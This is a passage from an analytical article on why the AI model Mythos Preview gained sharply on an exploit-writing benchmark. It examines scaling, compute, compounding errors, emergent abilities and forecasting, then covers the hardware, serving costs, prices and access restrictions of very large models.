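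Even the exact figure would not precisely predict capability. Fable 5 had the same loss as Mythos Preview and an AECI score of 169.9. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points with a loss only 0.002 lower, and Fable 5.2 then gained another 4.8 points with a loss 0.011 lower. Opus 5.5, with a loss of 0.243, scored 177.4, slightly more than an internal model from August with a lower loss of 0.238.

### Four meanings of "larger"

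When people say that a larger model caused the gain, they may mean that the model had more parameters, that Anthropic used more compute to train it, or that it came from a bigger effort. The evidence is different for each.

The model probably has more parameters, given Anthropic's leaked drafts and the high launch price, but the only public numbers are outside estimates, such as 8 trillion.

A model with more parameters need not use proportionally more computing. If all 8 trillion parameters were used for every token, 10²⁶ operations would be enough to train the model on only about 2 trillion tokens, far too few for its size. But many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. If one in eight were used, the same number of operations would be enough for about 17 trillion tokens.

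The example uses 10²⁶ operations because Anthropic recently disclosed how its models compare with that figure. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

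The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more computing than the threshold. He thinks several Opus models were probably below it. His figures for Anthropic's models are guesses, and he lowered some of them because of the disclosure. Mythos Preview may therefore have used several times as much computing as Opus 4.6, or only a little more.

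METR, which saw some of Anthropic's private data, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, according to a passage dprkay quotes. This doesn't rule out a large increase in compute for one model, because compute could have kept growing at its usual rapid pace. dprkay also suggests that Opus 4.7 may have used less compute than the trend implied. If so, comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.7 makes Mythos Preview look more exceptional than it was.

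Anthropic gives most of the credit to better methods. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability, so much that a model's loss now indicates its ability far better than its total training compute does. McCandlish also credits better algorithms for much of the recent gain. Both have an interest in presenting their company as unusually efficient. But McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for a lower legal threshold, which he said could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so he was not simply promoting the company.

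The effects of new methods and more computing are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If a developer used such a method in a larger model, the extra efficiency would be due partly to the method and partly to the scale.

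Anthropic has published no figures on how much reinforcement learning Mythos Preview received. The Sonnet models show that training after pretraining can add many points to a Claude model's score. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late, which is the explanation nostalgebraist prefers, much of the growth in its use would have come in the months before Mythos Preview. The model's gains were also largest on work that a computer can check, which fits a gain from reinforcement learning.

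### How much of the gain came from size?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5, and sixteen months later Fable 5, which has the same loss as Mythos Preview, scored 169.9. The Sonnet models had been gaining about 1.3 points a month with no change in loss. If that rate had continued, it would account for about 21 of the 29 points, leaving a rough estimate of 8 for better pretraining. A larger model would explain only part of those 8 points, because better methods and data also lower the loss.

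This calculation could easily be wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first reasoning model, so some of the earlier gain may have been a one-off. The calculation also treats pretraining and later training as separate, although a better pretrained model probably made the later training more effective. And it covers sixteen months of progress, while Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so a change in model size could account for a larger share of the difference between those two models.

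Opus 5.5 provides better evidence. The Opus models are smaller than Mythos and Fable, yet by September 2026 Opus 5.5 had a lower loss than Mythos Preview and an AECI score 7.5 points above Fable 5's. At least by then, a model did not need to be as large as Mythos Preview to be as capable. The larger models may still have helped through distillation, which is training a smaller model on a larger one's output. dprkay suggests this is part of the reason the Opus models have been catching up.

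The public evidence suggests that size caused part of Mythos Preview's gain, probably less than half, but doesn't support a precise estimate. Size may have mattered most for timing, by letting Anthropic reach a level of general ability in April that its smaller models matched within about five months.

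## How can a modest general gain produce a large gain on one task?

A small improvement in ability can have a large effect on a long task, because the model has to get every step right. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in 250 trials. With the general gains described above, this effect would give Mythos Preview between 7 and 87 successes, but it succeeded 181 times. The rest of the difference probably comes from particular obstacles that stopped Opus 4.6 almost every time, and perhaps also because Mythos Preview is better at noticing a failed step and trying again.

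### Compounding errors

Suppose that a task takes n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that any error ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then pⁿ. If an exploit takes 50 steps, a success rate of 0.8% means getting each step right 90.8% of the time, and a success rate of 72.4% means getting each step right 99.4% of the time. A modest improvement on each step therefore produces about 90 times as many finished exploits.

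Nobody has published how many steps these exploits take, so 50 is only an illustration, but the required fall in the error rate per step depends little on that number. With 50 steps, the error rate has to fall about 14-fold, from 9.2% to 0.64%. With 10 steps it has to fall 12-fold, and with 1,000 steps 15-fold. When errors are rare, the natural logarithm of the success rate on a task of n steps is roughly −n times the error rate per step. The ratio of two models' error rates on the same task is therefore roughly the ratio of the logarithms of their success rates, which doesn't depend on n. Here it is ln 0.008 divided by ln 0.724, or about 15.

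Compounding therefore makes the Firefox result less surprising, but the improvement is still large. Mythos Preview would have had to make about one-fifteenth as many errors per step as a model released two months earlier.

The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, errors are independent, accuracy stays the same throughout the attempt, and the model never recovers from a mistake. It also treats the 250 trials as equally hard. If some were harder than others, the error rate would have to fall by more than 15-fold, because Opus 4.6's few successes would have come mainly from the easier ones.

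In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. The number of steps at which it has an even chance of success is ln 0.5 divided by ln p. That gives about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, therefore makes this length about ten times as great.

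One experiment tested this with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of common words paired with numbers. On every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15. Within the same family, larger models lasted longer, although most had started equally accurate.

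The experiment also showed that accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. When the researchers replaced earlier answers with wrong ones, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. Adding numbers is very different from writing exploits, and Sinha and colleagues regard improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

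### Is the general gain large enough?

To compare a 15-fold fall in errors with METR's time horizons, we need a link between error rates and task length. Ord (2025) proposes a simple one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Under this model, each minute that a task would take a human carries the same risk of failure, so an AI model's 50% time horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. If an AI model has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

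On this model, if the failure rate falls to one-fifteenth, the time horizon becomes 15 times as long, so Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours would become about 180 hours. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, with an upper limit of 55 hours.

The table reverses the calculation. It converts each of several measures of the general gain into a fall in the failure rate, then shows the success rate that fall would predict on the Firefox test. For the programming benchmarks, the conversion uses the same ratio of logarithms as before.

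| Measure | Fall in failure rate | Predicted Firefox success |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, from 12 to 16 hours | 1.3-fold | 2.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.1-fold | 10% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2.5-fold | 14% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.4-fold | 24% |
| Time horizon, from 12 to 55 hours | 4.6-fold | 35% |
| Actual Firefox result | 15-fold | 72.4% |

A gain of the size seen in programming could multiply the number of working exploits by between 13 and 30. That is a large effect from a fairly modest gain, but it is still well short of the actual increase. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were at the bottom of its METR interval and Mythos Preview's were at the top of its own, the prediction would be 63%, which is closer. This is unlikely, because METR measured both models on the same tasks, so a flaw in the tasks would probably have pushed both estimates in the same direction.

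The result depends on the failure rate being constant, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be between a quarter and a sixth, and for Opus 4.6 it was a tenth. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that replaced the constant rate with a Weibull curve. The curve has an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the risk of failure stays the same during a task, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton estimated k to be about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans.

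If k were 0.6 within a single task, compounding would be a much worse explanation of the Firefox result, because the time horizon would have to become about 90 times as long to produce it.

But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's data don't establish that the risk falls over the course of a task. METR's curve compares different tasks. Suppose every task has a constant risk per minute, but the risk is higher in some tasks than in others. The long tasks that a model completes will mostly be low-risk ones, so the risk will seem to fall with length even though it is constant within each task.

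Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these possibilities. Zhao calculates that one analysis of METR's repeated runs corresponds to a k of about 1.6. With that k, a roughly fivefold increase in the time horizon, to about 64 hours, would be enough. This is only a little above METR's upper limit.

Even this more favourable figure assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own, which may be false. Zhao tested this assumption on two open-weight models in four experiments. Each time, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause.

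Compounding could therefore explain nearly all of the result, but only if the failure rate rises during a task and the general gain was near the top of METR's range. More likely, something specific to writing exploits also improved.

### A missing skill

The same two success rates can arise when one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose both models get each of 49 steps right 99.4% of the time, but Opus 4.6 gets the remaining step right only 1.1% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.8%. If the next model does that step as well as the others, its success rate is 72.4%. Average accuracy across all 50 steps rises only from 97.4% to 99.4%, which might barely change the score on a broad test of ability.

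The Firefox scores record partial as well as full control, so they offer a rough check on whether the gain came from a single skill. Opus 4.6 reached at least partial control in 38 trials and full control in two of those, or 5%. Mythos Preview reached at least partial control in 210 trials and full control in 181 of those, or 86%. Mythos Preview reached partial control much more often and also went on to full control much more often, so one missing skill near the end cannot explain the whole gain.

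In the version of the test without the two favourite bugs, Mythos Preview still reached partial control in 213 trials, but it finished only 11, or 5%. It had nearly always finished when those bugs were available. If all the steps were about equally hard, removing two bugs should not have made such a difference. Mythos Preview seems to have met a specific obstacle in the remaining bugs, much as Opus 4.6 had with all of them.

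The two bugs also help explain why the score rose so steeply. Almost every success relied on them, so the 250 trials were closer to many repeats of one or two tasks than to 250 different tasks. Once a model can exploit those bugs reliably, it succeeds in most of the trials. Improvement is more gradual on a more varied test. Of ExploitGym's 898 flaws, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 and Mythos Preview exploited 157. By the same arithmetic, the failure rate had to fall by at least 2.3-fold, which is within the range of the general gains in the table.

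ExploitBench offers further evidence of an obstacle. Anthropic describes escaping V8's internal sandbox as a "capability cliff". Mythos Preview often escaped, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 almost never did. We would expect this pattern if the other two models lacked a necessary skill, but ordinary compounding could also produce it if escaping takes many steps. GPT-5.5 also escaped twice, which suggests that its skill was weak rather than absent.

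METR's repeated runs also suggest that a model's success depends heavily on which task it faces. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of runs, the model either always succeeded at the task or always failed. If the runs had been independent of each other, the figure would have been about 60%, because random slips would produce more mixed results. A model that always fails a task may lack a skill the task requires, but it would also fail repeatedly if the task were hard throughout.

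### All-or-nothing scoring

The ratio of 90 counts only finished exploits. Anthropic also gave half a point for partial control, and with those half points included, the average score rose from 8.0% to 78.2%, or about tenfold. Strict scoring therefore accounts for most of the ratio, but the gap is about 70 percentage points either way.

Strict scoring can also hide early progress. A model that could write a working exploit once in 1,000 attempts would have a 78% chance of scoring zero in 250 trials. Its success rate could increase several times over before anyone noticed.

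For exploits, however, the strict score matters because an attacker usually needs a finished program. A half-finished exploit does not copy the secret file. Partial credit is still useful for forecasting progress.

### Noticing a failure and trying again

The compounding formula assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. In exploit writing, a model can often run its program, check whether it worked as expected, and go back and try something else if it didn't.

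Even one retry can make a large difference. In the table, the model still has a 90.8% chance of getting each of 50 steps right on the first attempt. It detects some of its failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same 90.8% chance of success.

| Share of failed steps noticed | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Half | 7.6% |
| 90% | 43% |
| All | 65% |

The model's first attempts don't improve, but its success rate rises from less than 1% to nearly two-thirds. Much of the 15-fold fall in errors could therefore come from better checking. Checking and retrying only helps when the failure was partly bad luck, because a model that lacks a skill will probably fail the second time too.

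*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports some evidence that models have improved in this way. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed attempts and found that newer models were much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the same action. They still struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for information. This fits the uneven gains of Mythos Preview, which were largest where a computer can check the answer and smallest in work that depends on judgement. But nobody has published how often Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 noticed their failed steps on the Firefox test, so better checking is a plausible explanation without direct evidence.

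### Larger token budgets

Checking and retrying take tokens, so the token budget limits how much a model can benefit from them. The budget can also create a threshold, because a model will score zero on a task that needs more text than the budget allows, however skilled it is.

Sinha and colleagues found that letting models write out their reasoning greatly increased how many numbers they could add up in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Using the extra computing to generate several separate answers and take the most common one helped only slightly.

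Anthropic has not published the budgets for the Firefox benchmark, but a difference in budget is unlikely to be the main cause. Opus 4.6 would need about 160 attempts per trial to reach a 72.4% success rate, assuming the attempts were independent. Extra time also did not help Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. A larger budget mainly helps a model that can keep making progress, so a larger budget probably amplified Mythos Preview's other advantages.

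### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers argued about sudden gains well before Mythos Preview. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples was three-digit arithmetic, on which the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion.

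Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the major design changes they had suggested.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused most of these jumps. They explained the jumps with the same compounding formula. If a model must get every digit of an answer right, steady improvement on each digit produces a sudden rise in correct answers. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the improvement became smooth. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, even when every digit had to be right. On BIG-Bench,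 a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

Wei and colleagues had already accepted that strict scoring could disguise gradual improvement, but pointed out that jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get right. Later work supports them to some extent. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked both accuracy and a continuous measure, the probability that models gave to the correct answer. Both improved only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where changing the metric does not remove the jump. It also argues that the usual test for emergence is too strict, because scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from successively larger models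 would not pass it.

More recent experiments that vary the random seed suggest that each side is partly right. The seed is the number that determines a model's starting parameters and often the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned the skill and a group that had not, with few in between, even when the researchers used a smooth metric. But the share that succeeded rose gradually as the models got larger.

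In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of sudden capability gains by examining language models at many points in training, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every model with at least 160 million parameters learned to do it, but some smaller ones never did. Each successful model learned it abruptly, but at a different point in training, and larger models tended to learn it earlier.

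The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which control what earlier parts of a text it uses. When the researchers copied the new patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump, most of the skill appeared at once. This is the clearest demonstration that one missing part can block an ability even when the other parts are in place.

All of these seed experiments tested simple skills in small models. The largest model that Baherwani and colleagues studied had 410 million parameters, and outside estimates for Mythos are about 20,000 times that. Zhao, Qin and colleagues also tested language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but to save computing they reset only the upper part of each model instead of retraining it from the start. Nobody has tested whether skill at writing exploits varies between training runs in the same way, because that would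 require training a frontier model many times. We therefore can't tell whether another run of Mythos Preview's training would have produced the same skill.

Researchers also disagree about whether to call these jumps "emergence". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that the term, as used in the study of complex systems, requires evidence of a new and simpler organisation inside the model, and that a sudden rise in a score is not enough.

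### Why the date of one skill is hard to forecast

A general measure adds up many skills, so early and late arrivals tend to cancel out. If 100 skills each had an even chance of appearing by next January, independently of the others, the total would almost certainly be between 40 and 60, but any particular skill would be as likely to be missing as present. Real skills are not independent, since many depend on the same improvements in training. This makes the total less predictable than in the example, but still more predictable than most of the individual skills.

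Mythos Preview's time horizon shows that such forecasts can work. On 7 April 2026, before METR had published a result, Donahue (2026) used the model's general benchmark scores to predict a horizon of 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*. METR later reported at least 16 hours. The close match was partly luck, because METR's margin of error was wide.

Single benchmarks are harder to forecast, even when the underlying improvement is regular. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, the probability of the correct answer rose closely in line with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was compared with the probabilities of the wrong options,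 the same was true for only about 40%, and accuracy was even less predictable. A model answers correctly only if it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong one, and the probabilities of the wrong options fluctuate as models grow.

Even someone who knew Opus 4.6's success rate and the general trend exactly would have struggled to predict when the Firefox result would arrive. If the time horizon doubled every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, success would have reached 72.4% after about 17 months under Ord's constant failure rate. With a k of 0.6 within each task, it would have taken about 28 months, and with a k of 1.6 about 10. It actually took two months. A forecast made before Opus 4.6 would have been even harder, because earlier success rates were all zero and showed no trend to extrapolate.

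Developers can still look for warning signs by running enough trials to detect very low success rates and recording how far each failed attempt got. Opus 4.6's many unfinished exploits were good evidence that its successors would soon write more working ones, but developers could not have used them to predict whether this would happen with the next model or the one after that.

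## What does a larger model add to the work of running it?

A larger model needs more chips to answer each request, and those chips must exchange more data. The hardest step is moving from one server to several. After that, extra size probably adds less work than one would expect from the parameter counts, because providers with many users already spread much smaller models over many servers.

Anthropic does not publish the details of how it runs Mythos Preview, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. One of the largest is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026).

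### From prompt to answer

The parameters are stored in the memory of accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). The model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. It then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. For each new token, the chips read the parameters from memory again to calculate it.

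During decode, reading the parameters from memory usually takes longer than doing the arithmetic. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, lists a chip that holds 192 GB and reads 8,000 GB per second. If parameters filled the chip's memory and every token needed all of them, reading them once would take 24 milliseconds, so a user could get at most about 42 tokens per second.

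Serving one user at a time would waste most of the chip's capacity, because the chip can use each parameter for many users after reading it once. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (Huang, 2026) measured this on eight AMD processors. A single request produced 88.6 tokens a second, while 64 simultaneous requests produced 1,327 in total. That is 15 times the output from the same hardware, although each user's speed fell to about 21 tokens a second.

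The model also needs the earlier text for every new token. To avoid reprocessing that text, the serving software stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value (KV) cache. Every conversation has its own cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives a cache size of 70 KB per token for a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, or 70 GB for a million-token conversation. The memory left after the parameters are loaded therefore limits how many people can use the model at once.

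Larger models don't always have larger caches. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.2, but *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that K3's cache takes only about 25 GB per million tokens.

### How many chips do the parameters need?

Suppose each chip has 192 GB of memory, each server has eight chips, and each parameter takes one byte. A model with one trillion parameters then takes 1,000 GB, so it needs six chips and fits in one server. A model with five trillion takes 5,000 GB, so it needs 27 chips and four servers. The table adds the outside estimate of 8 trillion parameters for Mythos and shows the effect of storing each parameter in half a byte (4 bits).

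| Parameters | Chips, one byte each | Servers | Chips, half a byte each | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 trillion | 27 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 8 trillion | 42 | 6 | 21 | 3 |

These are minimums for the parameters alone, and deployments also need memory for the KV cache. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, has 1 trillion parameters (*Kimi K2*, 2025). At one byte each, the parameters would almost fill the memory of a server with eight H200 chips, which have about 141 GB each. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* lists 16 of these chips as the smallest practical set-up for long prompts.

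When a model is close to the memory limit of one server, a small increase in size can double the hardware it needs. The cloud company Hyperstack (2026) downloaded Kimi K3 in its 4-bit form and found that the files took 1,561 GB. A server with eight 192 GB chips holds 1,536 GB, about 25 GB too little. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a widely used serving program, lists a minimum of 16 NVIDIA B200 chips. On the newer B300, which has 288 GB, the model fits in a server of eight.

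### Why mixture of experts saves computation but not memory

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts. A small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, which saves a lot of arithmetic. But the router may pick any of the others for the next token, so all of them have to be in memory.

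Serving many users together also removes much of the saving in memory reads. If 64 users' tokens were routed to experts at random, together they would need about 68% of Kimi K3's experts in each layer, so the chips would still read most of the model.

The design also needs many users to keep the chips busy. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that, if each parameter takes one byte, a chip does about two operations per byte of parameters for each token in a batch. The 192 GB chip above can do about 440 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it needs a batch of about 220 tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert needs that many tokens. Each of Kimi K3's experts gets only one token in 56 on average, so the whole batch must be about 12,000 tokens. This is a strong reason to pool users across many servers.

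An operator with few users can keep some experts in cheaper memory outside the accelerators. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) used this method to run the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on two B200s, whose combined memory could not hold all of the model's experts. The paper describes the method as a budget option for handling a few requests at once.

### Three ways to split a model

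Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the chips, which then have to combine their partial results, typically twice per layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a set of whole layers, and each chip passes its output to the next. The chips exchange much less data than in tensor parallelism, but some sit idle unless several requests are being processed at once. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, sends each token to the experts it needs, and then collects the results.

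*Kimi K3*, a guide to another serving program, SGLang, compares several ways to split the model across 16 GB200 chips. The test measured prefill with 32 prompts at a time, each 8,192 tokens long.

| Split | Input tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|
| Pipeline with 16 stages | 4,550 |
| Pipeline with 8 stages, each layer split across two chips | 3,596 |
| Expert parallelism for the experts, tensor parallelism for attention | 2,407 |
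| Tensor parallelism across all 16 chips | 1,652 |

The best way of splitting the model across chips was nearly three times as fast as the worst on identical hardware. With fewer than about eight requests at a time, however, the 16-stage pipeline reached only 1,227 tokens per second per chip, versus 1,947 for the expert split. Operators therefore need to know their traffic before choosing a split, and may have to change the split when the traffic changes.

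How the model is split across chips also affects how many conversations fit in memory. With 16 chips of 192 GB, Kimi K3's parameters leave about 94 GB free on each. Under plain tensor parallelism, every chip keeps a full copy of each conversation's KV cache, so the group has room for only three conversations of a million tokens. Dividing the caches among the chips would make room for about 60. Both figures ignore other uses of memory. SGLang therefore offers another kind of parallelism that divides the cache, which gives the operator one more setting to get right.

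### What happens beyond one server?

Chips within a server usually have much faster links to each other than to chips in other servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) calculates what a slow link does to a mixture-of-experts model. Each chip handles 32 tokens, each token goes to nine experts, and the data for each trip is about 7,000 numbers, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back:

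(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB per second = 121 microseconds

Allowing two such periods for each of the model's 61 layers gives 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits a user to about 68 tokens a second, however fast the chips are. A link of 900 GB per second shortens the exchange to 6.7 microseconds and raises the limit to about 1,200 tokens a second.

How much of this delay users notice depends on the software. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated Kimi K3 in 192 set-ups and found that communication took 89.4% of the total time on average. But its computation and communication times add up exactly to the total, so the simulation didn't account for doing both at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, found that communication within a layer took less time than computation and could run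 alongside it without adding delay. DeepSeek's software for overlapping the two ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives that didn't overlap them. The simulation therefore probably overstates the delay for developers that can write such software and is more accurate for those that can't.

Size was not the main influence in the simulation either. Communication took up 95.6% of the time for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an even larger share than for Kimi K3, which has ten times as many parameters. Kimi K3 took 2.35 times as long overall.

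Scheduling becomes harder too. If many tokens need the same expert, the chip that holds it falls behind and the others wait. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes copying the busiest experts and updating the selection about every ten minutes. Large services also often run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, because prefill mainly needs arithmetic and decode mainly needs memory speed. The software then has to move each conversation's cache from the prefill group to the decode group.

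The two groups can use chips from different makers. *Demystifying the Design Space and Best Practices for Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (2026) describes a commercial deployment of GLM-5.1 that ran prefill on chips from the Chinese company MetaX and decode on NVIDIA chips, with a different number format on each. The deployment handled about 108,000 input tokens and 827 output tokens per second, with 90% of the input already in the cache.

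Setting this up takes skilled work. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes how a team that runs models on a supercomputer tried several ways to serve GLM-5 from two servers. The team abandoned one because the software did not exist for its type of processor. The cloud company Lambda warns that a two-server set-up for Kimi K3 will freeze at the first exchange between servers unless the operator adds certain settings. SGLang lists recipes for about a dozen kinds of hardware, but had verified the speed of only two configurations on the final parameters. It advises operators to measure accuracy again before relying on any of them.

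### What do providers actually use?

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on nine of the 80 GB chips that DeepSeek used. Yet *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek ran prefill in units of 32 chips and decode in units of 144 chips, spread over 18 servers. Each decode chip produced about 1,850 tokens a second. Over one day in February 2025, the service for DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, R1, used 227 servers on average and 278 at its peak, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that the service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens that day, at an estimated cost of $87,072.

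DeepSeek chose such large units for throughput. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that adding servers to one set-up can raise each server's output as well as the total. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports similar results on different hardware, with 96 H100 chips producing 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip server.

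Reports on Kimi K3 show what the same methods require at four times the size.

| Kimi K3 deployment | Chips | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| One user, 16 GB300 chips | 16 | 118 tokens a second |
| The same, with a second model drafting tokens | 16 | 370 tokens a second |
| Test for maximum total output | 64 | about 3,000 tokens a second per chip |
| Older H100 chips in four servers | 32 | no speed given, $64 an hour |

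The first two rows come from vLLM, the third from SGLang and the last from Hyperstack. Moonshot AI recommends groups of 64 or more chips with fast links. That minimum is lower than the 144 chips DeepSeek used for decoding with a much smaller model, though Moonshot's newer chips have far more memory.

A big provider therefore already has most of this complexity with a mid-sized model, and a larger one adds more. The difference matters much more to someone who runs a model for a few users. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* tested two models on cards without fast links between them. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, ran on four cards and answered 97.2% of requests on time at 0.02 requests a second. A version of Kimi K2, with 1 trillion parameters, ran on eight cards and in one set-up answered only 16.7% on time at 0.005 requests a second.

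### Do prices reflect the extra work?

*Claude Model Pricing* (2026), Anthropic's price list from 31 August, shows every Opus model from 4.5 to 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The Mythos models cost five times as much in April, twice as much in June and 1.6 times as much in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The KV cache sometimes narrows the gap in practice. On the August list, reusing a million tokens of cached input costs $0.25 with Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1, but $0.50 with Opus 5. A task that reads a million tokens, 90% of them from the cache, and writes 20,000 would cost about $2.23 with Fable 5.1 and $1.45 with Opus 5, before any fee for storing the cache. The larger model would therefore cost about 1.5 times as much for that task. The gap can widen if a model writes more. CloudZero (2026), which sells cost-tracking software, cites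 independent tests in which Fable 5.2 cost about twice as much per task as Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, although its price per token was 20% lower.

Prices are also a poor guide to size across companies. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but costs less than Opus 5, at $3 and $15. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait and double for a faster version of Mythos 5.2, so the price depends on scheduling as well as the model.

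### Was access limited by supply or by safety?

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview for safety reasons, and its announcement does not mention a shortage of chips. The company then widened access in stages. It added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, and since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

A chip shortage may still have affected the launch, and a high price would fit that explanation. But a shortage can't explain the restrictions on the latest version, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2, the same model with extra safeguards, to everyone at the same price, so the vetting for Mythos 5.2 is about safety.

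On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers for a different reason, a government directive (WaveSpeed, 2026). It restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations after the government lifted the export controls.

### What makes large models easier to run?

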